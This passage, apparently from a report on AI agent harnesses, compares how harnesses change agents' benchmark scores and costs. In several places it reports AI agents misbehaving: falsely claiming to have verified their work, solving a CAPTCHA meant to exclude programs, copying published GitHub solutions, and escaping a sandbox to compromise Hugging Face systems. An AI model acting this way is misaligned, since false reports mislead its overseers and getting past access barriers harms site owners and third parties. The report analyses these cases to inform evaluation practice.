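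Harnesses also differ in how they treat a reply that reaches the length limit. Pi ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the model's partial reasoning and asks it to continue. Of the 100 runs in which openJiuwen did this, 48 scored above zero. Some differences don't reflect such design choices. Broken connections to the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4. The researchers count these as failures of the harness to recover, but a more reliable connection might have given Pi a better score.

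More checking didn't always help. As with outer loops, a check adds little if it shares the agent's mistake. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of those its final report said it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output, found no difference and reported a perfect match. When openJiuwen prompted it to check again, it repeated the faulty comparison. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

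A higher score can also come from behavior that an operator wouldn't want. One task led to a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out of a website. In all three harnesses tested, GPT-6 Astra stopped and asked the user to complete it. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen twice sent the model a standard message to continue, and the model then transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and finished the task with full marks.

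Other studies support the idea that harnesses often matter by keeping a run going. Wang and colleagues found that their five harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in its score on the questions answered under all five. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in their study. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two settings of one harness. One kept the full history, and the other shortened old tool results and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a small context window, the agent fixed a larger share of the failing tests under the second setting on all three coding benchmarks. With a large window, the two settings produced similar results on two of the three.

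### Publishing the harness with the score

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark score come with a Harness Card, which describes the harness under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the harness logs), verification and governance (what the agent may do). The card for their full harness includes a limit of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and a context of 32,000 tokens. They also propose that anyone comparing models either run them all in one declared harness or test at least two models in at least two harnesses. The CORE-Bench team likewise wants AI companies to name the harness behind their published results.

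The card would have recorded both faults described above. It has entries for time limits under execution and for stopping rules under scheduling, so a reader could have seen that Pi's shell had no time limit and that OpenHands stopped repeated actions. But the reader would still have to know that Kimi rarely recovers from the first fault and often triggers the second. How a harness interacts with a model can't be predicted from a description of the harness and has to be tested.

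One objection is that a standard harness would be simpler. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models if the harness is public, but they point out that any standard harness will suit some models better than others. For example, Opus 4.1 ranked above Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. A standard harness shows which model does best in that harness, but a different model may do best in the one a buyer uses.

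Customers buy the whole agent, so separating the model from the harness can be artificial when comparing products. Someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex as sold can compare their total scores. But a leaderboard that ranks models is meant to compare the models themselves, and readers can't assess that comparison without knowing which harness each model used.

Disclosure has practical limits too. Companies compete on their harnesses and may not want to publish the details. The source-code study of eleven agents found that a product's instructions can change without a new release. A card could therefore be out of date within days. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure might not stop a company from trying many harnesses and publishing the most flattering result. The card would be accurate for that harness but would omit the others the company tried.

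Testing several harnesses can be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 in model fees on their full grid of 1,800 runs. Long web tasks can cost much more. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000. A full grid is unrealistic for tests that expensive, but evaluators can still publish the settings of the one harness they used at almost no cost.

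## Whether stronger models make the harness matter less

A harness tuned to today's model may be of little use with next year's. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, an essay in the newsletter Latent Space, predicts that "models keep absorbing the harness into their weights" and that engineers will keep deleting whatever the models have absorbed. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) This absorption argument has three steps:

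1. Harnesses make up for weaknesses in models.
2. Training removes those weaknesses.
3. Developers will therefore delete most of today's harness work.

McAteer supports this view with a short history. In spring 2023 AutoGPT and BabyAGI, early programs that let a model pursue a goal on its own, gave models more freedom than they could handle. Coding tools such as Cursor and Copilot then put a person back in charge of each step. In February 2025 Claude Code let the model run the loop again, and McAteer says its team designed it for the next model's abilities. McAteer accepts that harnesses still matter, but expects that the part that survives will manage people's attention instead of the model's work.

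Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, disagree. They hold that recovery from errors belongs to the harness. Guo and colleagues take a middle position. They expect training to move short routines into the model, while the harness keeps supplying access to the outside world, stored state and safety controls.

### Why both sides could be right

McAteer points out that an agent with 95% reliability at each step finishes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. The same arithmetic shows how the value of a harness could change as models improve. If an agent gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and the harness catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, then

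$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

With a harness that catches half of all errors (*c* = 0.5), the results are:

| Reliability per step | Steps | Success with no errors caught | Success with half caught | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 35.8% | 60.3% | 24.4 |
| 99% | 20 | 81.8% | 90.5% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 200 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 200 | 13.4% | 36.7% | 23.3 |

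On the short task, the better model gains less from the harness. On the long task, the weaker model fails with or without it, and the better model gains about as much as the weaker one did on the short task. The numbers are only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent and a harness won't catch the same share of errors from every model. But they suggest that better models could make a harness unnecessary for one job and newly useful for another.

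### Gains in weaker and stronger models

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harness matters less for stronger models. They ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, ranked by coding ability within each family, in both mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, a much more elaborate harness.

On 300 issue-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-swe-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. That fits the absorption argument, but the drop is only ten tasks. If the two harnesses get different results on a fifth of the tasks, each lead has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance alone could explain it. With the DeepSeek models, but not the Qwen models, the lead rose before it fell. OpenCode added little for R1, more for the models in the middle, and almost nothing for V4-Pro, which scored 34.3%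 in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-swe-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that R1 was too weak to use a complex harness and V4-Pro was strong enough to manage without one.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did consistently better in OpenCode. On the full set of 200, OpenCode raised V4-Pro's score from 45.1 to 52.5, compared with a gain of less than a point on repairs. On GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied jobs that involve existing repositories, the benefit also appeared only in the stronger models.

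Task length may explain the difference, as in the arithmetic above. Hu and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on issue repair, because benchmarks of that kind get so much attention. If so, training removed a weakness, but only for one type of work.

Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-swe-agent one at a time and reran ProgramBench to see which ones still helped the two strongest models.

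| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Helper agents with jobs designed for this benchmark | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| A task list for planning | small gain | small gain |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts, including general helpers and skills | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning, the function that a model can most obviously take over, added little. Compression did harm, probably because it dropped detailed requirements that the agent needed later. The most useful additions changed how the agent studied the original program. With mini-swe-agent alone, Qwen ran the program jq 133 times to see how it behaved, and its copy passed only 25% of the tests. With all the parts, it ran jq 43 times and its copy passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, the problem was too few runs. Using mini-swe-agent alone,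 Qwen ran calcurse only 3 times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. With all the parts, it ran calcurse 45 times and its copy passed 75%.

Training could plausibly teach models when to stop investigating, so this gain may not last. Hu and colleagues also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made the models look more dependent on the harness than they are in normal use.

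### Leaderboards and small experiments

Guo and colleagues collected results from SWE-bench Verified, where the gap between the best and worst harness narrowed from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. The set of harnesses changed between models, however, and their last Claude entry combines Opus 4 with Opus 4.5. Comparing the same two harnesses throughout avoids both problems. SWE-agent with extra tools led mini-swe-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. (Hu and colleagues cite the same leaderboard results, so the two papers don't confirm each other here.)

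Part of this decline comes from rising scores, which leave fewer failures to fix. The share of mini-swe-agent's failures that the extra tools eliminated declined much less, from 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 21% with Sonnet 4 and 17% with Opus 4. But for OpenHands the share fell from 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16% with Sonnet 4, so rising scores don't explain the whole decline.

The gaps stayed wide on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median difference between a model's best and worst results was 13.6 points. The difference was 15.7 points for GPT-5 and 20.8 for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results come from public submissions, not a controlled experiment, and people may put more effort into harnesses for the leading models.

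micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, analyzed data from the software company Ramp on 13 current models. Each model ran in its own maker's harness and in a generic one with only a command line. Stronger models tended to lose less in the generic harness. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, while GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, lost 9.8.

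This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The trend explains 30% of the variation and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same score on the intelligence index that micjm used, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. The maker may matter as much as the model's strength, since the two strongest models named here come from Anthropic and the two that lost the most come from OpenAI.

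In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) had agents build the same product-search service ten times with a harness of specifications and automatic tests, and ten times without it. GPT-6 Sol passed all 178 acceptance tests in every run, with or without the harness. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the harness and in all 10 with it. This is what the absorption argument predicts, but the result comes from a single task, and Sol had no failures for the harness to prevent.

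Stronger models can gain more from a harness when tasks are harder. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness. METR, however, found that commercial harnesses gave no gain with models that were already strong.

### Models that fit on a laptop

The claim that harnesses make up for models' weaknesses is easiest to check in very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models with one to nine billion parameters. According to the paper, the harness supplies information that a larger model supplies for itself: when the context is about to run out, when a claim to have finished is false, what a step may cost, and where the agent's authority ends.

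In a later study, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), Wang and Huang ran Mingbird and four other harnesses on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. A program scored the files from 0 to 1, and any run that timed out scored 0.

| Parameters | Mingbird | Pi | OpenCode | Goose | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.372 | 0.029 |
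| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.150 |

Wang and Huang built the winning harness, so an independent repeat would be useful, but the run logs clearly show the weakness. On one task, the smallest model in Pi tried to open a folder with a badly formed path and received an error. It then asked for a folder listing 274 times, 273 of them identical, until the context was full. The Mingbird harness disabled the repeated call and cleared most of the history, and the model finished the task with a score of 0.786. When Wang and Huang switched off the rule that blocks repeated calls, the smallest model's average fell by 0.411, and it produced no files on eight tasks where it had previously produced some.

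The harness's checks on finished work had less effect. Switching off all six lowered the average by 0.080 for the smallest model and barely changed it for the two largest. Even the larger differences could be due to chance. The Mingbird paper had found a clearer benefit of 0.152 from a similar set of checks, using three runs per task instead of one.

These results can't show whether the harness effect shrinks as models grow. On the 15 tasks with usable runs throughout, Mingbird's lead over its best rival fell from 0.461 with the smallest model to 0.071 with the largest, partly because several harnesses reached full marks on the easier tasks. Over the same range, the gap between the best and worst harness grew from 0.653 to 0.782. It stayed wide because mini-swe-agent requires a reply format that the Qwen models rarely produce. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also comes from a different family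 from the other three. Wang and Huang acknowledge all this and draw no conclusion about the trend.

### What repeated calls can add

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) explains why even a model that can solve hard problems can benefit from a simple program that calls it repeatedly. The example problem is to decide whether any route leads from *s* to *t* on a map of one-way streets.

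1. The harness asks the model only whether a street runs directly from one place to another. The model just has to look this up on the map.
2. The harness starts at *s*, marks every place that one street can reach, and repeats the process from each of those places. On a map with *N* places, this takes at most *N*² questions and a list with one mark for each place.
3. Without the harness, the model has to answer the whole question from the map. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can do many operations side by side but only a fixed number one after another.
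4. Most complexity theorists believe that no computation of this kind can solve the route problem for every map.

In the notation of complexity theory, the assumption behind the last step is

$$\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$$

TC⁰ contains the problems that such fixed-depth computations can solve, and the route problem is among the hardest in NL. The theorem depends on the assumption, which nobody has proved.

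Letting the model reason briefly before it answers doesn't help. If the reasoning has at most *c* log₂ *n* tokens, where *n* is the length of the input, and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of size *V*, then the number of possible texts is

$$V^{\,c\log_2 n} = n^{\,c\log_2 V}$$

This grows only as a power of *n*, so a fixed-depth circuit of manageable size could check every possible text at once. The reasoning therefore adds nothing that such a circuit couldn't already do. But the theorem covers only very short reasoning. A map with 1,000 places has a million entries, and log₂ of a million is about 20, so the limit for that map is some small multiple of 20 tokens. Current models often write thousands, and the theorem doesn't rule out that they could carry out the search in that text.

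Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn a harness's strategy. One task was to generate 64 correctly nested brackets of four types. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target, on a five-by-five grid. They trained a tiny model with 680,000 parameters on each task and put it in a harness that searched through possible moves. For the brackets, the harness scored each step and undid unpromising ones. For Sokoban, they tried both this method and one that kept a list of positions and explored the most promising first. Then they trained a second model, the student, on records of these searches and tested it without the harness.

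A student of the same size never caught up. It did worse than the original model without a harness if it learned from the records alone, and stayed close to the original's level if it started as a copy. More records, longer training and different record formats barely helped.

Larger students narrowed the gap with the small model in its harness, and large enough ones matched and then beat it. Simplifying the strategy also helped. When the bracket harness only deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again, a student of the original size learned to do the same on familiar kinds of sequence. In a separate arithmetic experiment with 20-step problems, a model matched its harness once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps.

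The researchers then tested Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics, where it solves about 31% of the problems alone. A harness that combined many attempts in a tree reached 43.6% with 85 calls per problem, while a student of the same size levelled off near 36%. A student with 4 billion parameters matched the harness, but it may simply have been better at mathematics, so this doesn't prove that it learned the harness's strategy.

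These results support the absorption argument only for a particular harness and a particular kind of problem. People can put the larger model in a harness too, and the theorem applies to any model of fixed depth that answers in one pass or after brief reasoning. How much a harness can add then depends on whether people give the model problems that are still too hard for it alone. Gains can also require many more calls. With QED-Nano, a small model trained for olympiad proofs, trees of up to seven calls brought no clear improvement, and only a much larger tree did.

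### Training inside a harness

Developers can also train a model while it works in a harness. The model attempts tasks with the harness's tools, a program grades the results, and training adjusts the weights to make actions from successful runs more likely. Guo and colleagues write that models now learn behaviors such as planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors this way, in settings increasingly similar to those where they will work.

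This kind of training can tie a model to its harness. Suppose the harness rejects an edit unless the quoted passage occurs only once in the file. A model trained there learns to quote long passages. That habit is useless in a harness that edits by line number, and the model has to work out a new method from the tool description. Developers who delete the original editing tool therefore lose some of what the training achieved.

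It is hard to tell how strong this tie is. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra did worse outside OpenAI's harness, which is consistent with it, but OpenAI's harness could also just be better than the generic one. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard is evidence against a strong tie. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's own Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. Teams may have built the higher-scoring harnesses with this benchmark in mind, so the comparison is a little unfair to the general products. A proper test would train copies of one model in different harnesses and then run each copy in the other harnesses.

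### Automatic harness search

If a new model needs a different harness, a program might be able to find one. Meta-Harness searches over the parts and settings of a harness and keeps versions that score well. Agentic Harness Engineering leaves the model unchanged and revises parts of the harness using detailed records of earlier runs.

Guo and colleagues report that harnesses found by Meta-Harness beat hand-designed ones on Terminal-Bench. With Claude Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 62.9% for Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Terminus-KIRA therefore achieved most of the same improvement over Terminus 2. Meta-Harness ran out of time in 7.9% of trials, compared with 18.2% for each of the other two, but its median trial used more than nine times as much input as Terminus 2's. Guo and colleagues give no comparable score for Agentic Harness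 Engineering.

Their survey also doesn't report whether either method's gains carried over to other models or tasks. They may not have, since Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the best harness usually changed with the benchmark, even for the same model. A search can also favor rules that work only on the tasks used for scoring. But a harness that works with only one model may still be worthwhile if a program can produce the next one cheaply. Automatic search would then make harness work easier to replace, whether or not that work lasts.

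### What a model can take over

Whether harness work remains useful after a change of model depends on the function it serves. The table applies the three steps of the absorption argument to the main functions of a harness.

| Function | Makes up for a weakness? | Does training remove the weakness? | Can developers delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Yes | Yes, in recent models | Mostly |
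| Planning and task lists | Yes | Largely, judging by the small gains in strong models | Often, after a test |
| Choosing what to keep in notes | Yes | Partly | The rules for choosing, but not the storage |
| Stopping repeated actions | Yes, especially in small models | Unclear | Not safely yet |
| Searching through many attempts | Yes, on problems too hard for the model alone | For a given problem, if the model grows enough | Only for problems it can now solve alone |
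| Running tools and storing files | No, a model only returns text | No | No |
| Permissions, sandboxing and records | No, they limit capable models too | No | No |

Several harness functions combine a decision with an action, and a model can take over only the decision. GPT-6 Astra often sets its own time limit for a command, but the harness still has to enforce it. A model can also decide which facts to record, but the harness has to store them. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that recovery needs a harness, although a better model may choose the next step without being told.

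Even a highly skilled model needs permissions. A company may forbid an agent to delete customer data even if the agent would do it flawlessly, and a more capable agent can find more ways around a weak restriction. Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, an article for Red Hat's developers, accept that capabilities are moving into the model but want permissions, sandboxing and policy to remain in the surrounding infrastructure. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents under evaluation at a frontier lab escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Red Hat adds that a model can reason its way around its own built-in safeguards, and recommends limits that the operating system enforces. Red Hat sells such protection, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

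Records also need to be independent of the agent, because its own reports can be wrong, as Kimi's often were in openJiuwen. Better training might make such reports more accurate, but an operator still needs a log from the program that ran the commands to check them.

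## What a benchmark lead costs

On the SWE-Bench Pro V2 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, both in Claude Code. Opus failed four of the 642 tasks and Fable failed six, so the lead is two tasks.

Dan and colleagues give every score a 95% confidence interval, which shows how far luck could have moved it. Opus's interval runs from 98.4% to 99.8% and Fable's from 98.0% to 99.6%. Suppose researchers drew many sets of 642 tasks from a much larger collection and calculated an interval from each set. About 95% of those intervals would contain the agent's score on the whole collection. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual approximation is

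$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 642 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, this gives a margin of 3.9 points either way, and halving it would take four times as many tasks. The approximation fails near 100%. If an agent failed only two tasks, the upper end of its interval would exceed 100%. Dan and colleagues use Wilson's version of the interval, which never exceeds 100% and here extends further below the score than above it.

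Two systems can differ in ability even if their intervals overlap. Kimi K3's interval, 96.0% to 98.5%, also just overlaps with Opus's. Because both systems attempted the same tasks, they can be compared more precisely by counting only the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. Kimi failed 16 tasks and Opus failed 4. The split is least uneven, at 16 to 4, if they never failed the same task, and even then two equally good systems would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. For Opus and Fable, the most uneven split possible is 2 to 0, which equally good systems would produce half the time.

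A lead that passes such a test can still disappear in another run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, three harnesses running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored within 0.2 points of each other on 445 tasks. In a repeat run, mini-swe-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. On a set of 45 hard tasks, rerunning an unchanged agent typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, as did switching harnesses. A team that tries two harnesses once each on a few dozen tasks will therefore have trouble telling whether a higher score reflects a better harness or chance.

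### Faults in the tasks

Confidence intervals also don't account for grading errors. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the benchmark's original 731 tasks and removed 89. The most common faults, affecting 247 tasks, were in the grading software or the environment. In another 141, the hidden tests required something that wasn't in the instructions. One of these tasks was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No agent had solved the task, but all five systems that tried it succeeded once the instructions included removing the ".app" ending.

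Other faults raised scores. With network access, one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it still solved only 237 of them, a loss equal to 16% of the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. For each revised instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone.

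Dan and colleagues say that small differences among the strongest systems on the repaired tasks are not differences in capability. An overall score can also hide a real difference. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by only 2 points on the full benchmark. The two do about equally well on 591 of its tasks, but on the 51 hardest, Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30.

The leaderboard doesn't list prices. Dan and colleagues give an average of $2.90 per task across all the Claude Code systems, so a reader can't tell whether the second-placed system was cheaper than the first.

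### From tokens to a bill

Because each call resends the history, total input tokens grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each later call adds 2,000. A 20-step run then sends 580,000 input tokens, and a 40-step run sends 1.96 million. If the harness caps the context at 16,000 tokens, the 20-step run sends 308,000.

Fewer tokens don't always mean a smaller bill. Output costs more than new input, and cached input, the unchanged opening text that the provider can reuse, costs less. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build repositories from scratch, prices Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. If a share *h* of the input comes from the cache, and a cached token costs a fraction *κ* of the full price, the average price of an input token is

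$$p_{\text{in}}\,(1 - h + \kappa h)$$

At Gemini's prices, *κ* is 0.05, and the input for the two 20-step runs would cost:

| Run | Input tokens | Of which new | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 580,000 | 48,000 | $1.16 | $0.15 |
| Capped at 16,000 | 308,000 | 112,000 | $0.62 | $0.24 |

With caching, the capped run sends about half as many tokens as the full-history run but costs over 60% more. The full history only grows at the end, so everything before the newest 2,000 tokens comes from the cache. The capped run keeps the opening 10,000 tokens and drops the oldest tool results to make room for new ones. From the fifth step on, this changes the text right after the opening, so the provider has to process the remaining 6,000 tokens at full price.

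In this example, the cap saves money only if a cached token costs more than about 19% of a new one. Actual prices fall on both sides of that threshold. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cached input costs 3.3% of the full price with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 28.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash. A harness can avoid much of the penalty by compressing rarely and heavily instead of trimming at every step.

Output can be a large share of an agent's bill despite being a small share of its tokens, because it costs more per token than input, especially cached input. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites a ratio of about 100 input tokens to one output token for agents in production, and concludes that input accounts for nearly the whole bill. That conclusion is too strong once caching applies. At that ratio, if 95% of the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the price, and output costs five times as much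 as new input, output makes up about a quarter of the bill. The share was higher in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which broke down spending on coding tasks at Kimi K3's list prices. With low reasoning effort, output was 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost, while cached input was 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost.

### Cost per solved task

Cost per solved task is the total spending on all attempts, failures included, divided by the number of tasks solved. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the pass rate gives the same figure. Li, Zhou and colleagues report the costs of three configurations on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

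| Model and harness | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Pi | $4.66 | 38 | $294 | $7.73 |
| GPT-6 Astra in DeepSeek Harness | $19.94 | 33 | $1,256 | $38.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Pi | $20.28 | 19 | $1,278 | $67.24 |

The total cost should include failed attempts because the user pays for them, and they are often the longest. In Dan and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one. Counting only successful runs would understate the cost of an unreliable agent.

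GPT-6 Astra cost more than four times as much in DeepSeek Harness as in Pi, mainly because it made more calls, 11,879 compared with 2,560. Each call also carried about a third more uncached input. Chance is unlikely to explain a cost difference this large. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs of a task generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and much of that variation should cancel out over 63 tasks. The lead of five solved tasks is less certain, because Li, Zhou and colleagues counted only one run per task.

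A configuration is on the Pareto frontier if no other configuration is at least as good on both cost and score and better on one of them. GPT-6 Astra in Pi is on the frontier because it has the highest score of all 22 configurations tested. The other two in the table are not, because Astra in Pi costs less and solves more. A buyer who cares only about cost and score can rule out every configuration off the frontier, and needs to decide how much a solved task is worth only when choosing between those on it.

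The harness affects cost more with some models than with others. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a hard coding task solved with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three harnesses cost only 14% more per solved task than the cheapest.

One reason for such differences is the system prompt and tool descriptions sent with every call, which take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-swe-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-swe-agent still used the most tokens of the three, and it took 141 steps while Claude Code took 104.

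### Testing a 40-fold gap

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Pass rates differed only slightly, but the number of tokens used per solved task varied roughly 40-fold.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
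| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The number of turns doesn't explain the gap. With Qwen, Goose averaged 17.96 turns per task and OpenCode 21.71. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks, so its average per turn was

$$\frac{28{,}142 \times 24}{50 \times 17.96} \approx 750 \text{ tokens}$$

The same calculation gives about 26,000 for OpenCode. The figure for Goose is implausibly low if it covers everything the model received, since even mini-swe-agent, a far smaller harness, sends 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each call before adding any history. Vats and Golev describe Goose as a heavyweight agent that loads the project's file tree in advance, and they gave all three harnesses a shared set of instructions.

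The token count Goose reported may not be the sum of all calls. Its documentation, as hosted by Mintlify, shows one count called "total_tokens" and a larger one called "accumulated_total_tokens". In the sample data, "total_tokens" is 225, while accumulated input alone is 1,500. Vats and Golev say they used a field that contains only a total, but they don't name the field.

If that field covers only the latest call, Goose's average of about 13,500 tokens per task is the size of one context, not the whole run. If the context grew steadily over 18 turns, the whole run would total an estimated 120,000 to 240,000 tokens, and OpenCode's disadvantage would be roughly two- to fivefold. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands doesn't involve Goose's count. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

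Vats and Golev mention accounting as a possible cause, but they call the 40-fold ratio robust because Goose reports totals. They also say 40 times the tokens means about 40 times the spending, all else equal. Caching makes that unlikely, because the extra tokens in a long run are mostly repeated history, which is billed at a discount.

Their paper also cites a 65-fold gap in input tokens from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper. They write that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, with 256.9 million and 3.9 million input tokens "respectively". Taken literally, this means the lower-scoring harness used far more tokens. But the same sentence calls this a "token difference for a 5.7-point accuracy gain", as if the extra tokens had produced the higher score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* takes the first reading, but its only source for the figure is Vats and Golev, so it doesn't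 settle which reading is right.

The two readings would lead to opposite advice. On the first, the better harness also uses far fewer tokens, while on the second, a gain of 5.7 points takes 65 times as many. The smaller total also looks suspiciously low. Even with only one attempt at each of the benchmark's 89 tasks, 3.9 million tokens is about 44,000 per task, less than a tenth of the 20-step example above. The total may leave out cached input.

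One such accounting error occurred in *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), which ran 80 private coding tasks both in the model maker's own harness and in an independent one called deepagents. Anthropic's software leaves cached tokens out of its input count, while deepagents includes them. Arjmandi's program added the cached tokens to both counts, so it counted them twice for deepagents. It recorded a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, as 1,950.

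Arjmandi withdrew the original cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.8 and recalculated them from the raw records. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness, and with GPT-5.5 it cost 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. Pass rates differed by 1.25 points with each model, in opposite directions, and neither difference was significant.

The actual charges support only half of the correction. The new estimate came within 4% of the charges to the OpenAI account but fell 29% short on the Anthropic account, where 58 runs had ended without recording their usage. If all the unaccounted spending came from runs in Anthropic's own harness, the ratio for Opus drops to 0.7, making deepagents cheaper. If it all came from deepagents runs, the ratio rises to 2.3.

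### Paying by the hour

Companies that run open-weight models on their own or rented processors pay for time instead of tokens. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, compares Codex, Claude Code and Pi on 64 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, ran on one processor at $4.54 an hour, while GLM-5.3-Flash needed four processors.

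| Model and harness | Tasks solved | Processor cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen in Codex | 31 | $9.40 | $0.30 |
| Qwen in Claude Code | 33 | $10.26 | $0.31 |
| Qwen in Pi | 28 | $10.16 | $0.36 |
| GLM in Codex | 33 | $22.80 | $0.69 |
| GLM in Claude Code | 32 | $45.00 | $1.41 |
| GLM in Pi | 32 | $45.00 | $1.41 |

imec puts the cost of a solved task with GLM at $0.35 to $0.70, but those figures divide the bill by all 64 attempts. The finding that the harness can double the cost still holds. With GLM, Codex finished in 1.26 hours and Claude Code in 2.48. Codex had sent 192 million input tokens to the model, and Claude Code 480 million.

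The table also shows that Qwen in Claude Code solved as many tasks as GLM in Codex for less than half the money, a larger saving that imec doesn't emphasize. Only the first two rows are on the Pareto frontier. The second row has two more solved tasks than the first and costs 86 cents more, though a difference of two tasks could be luck.

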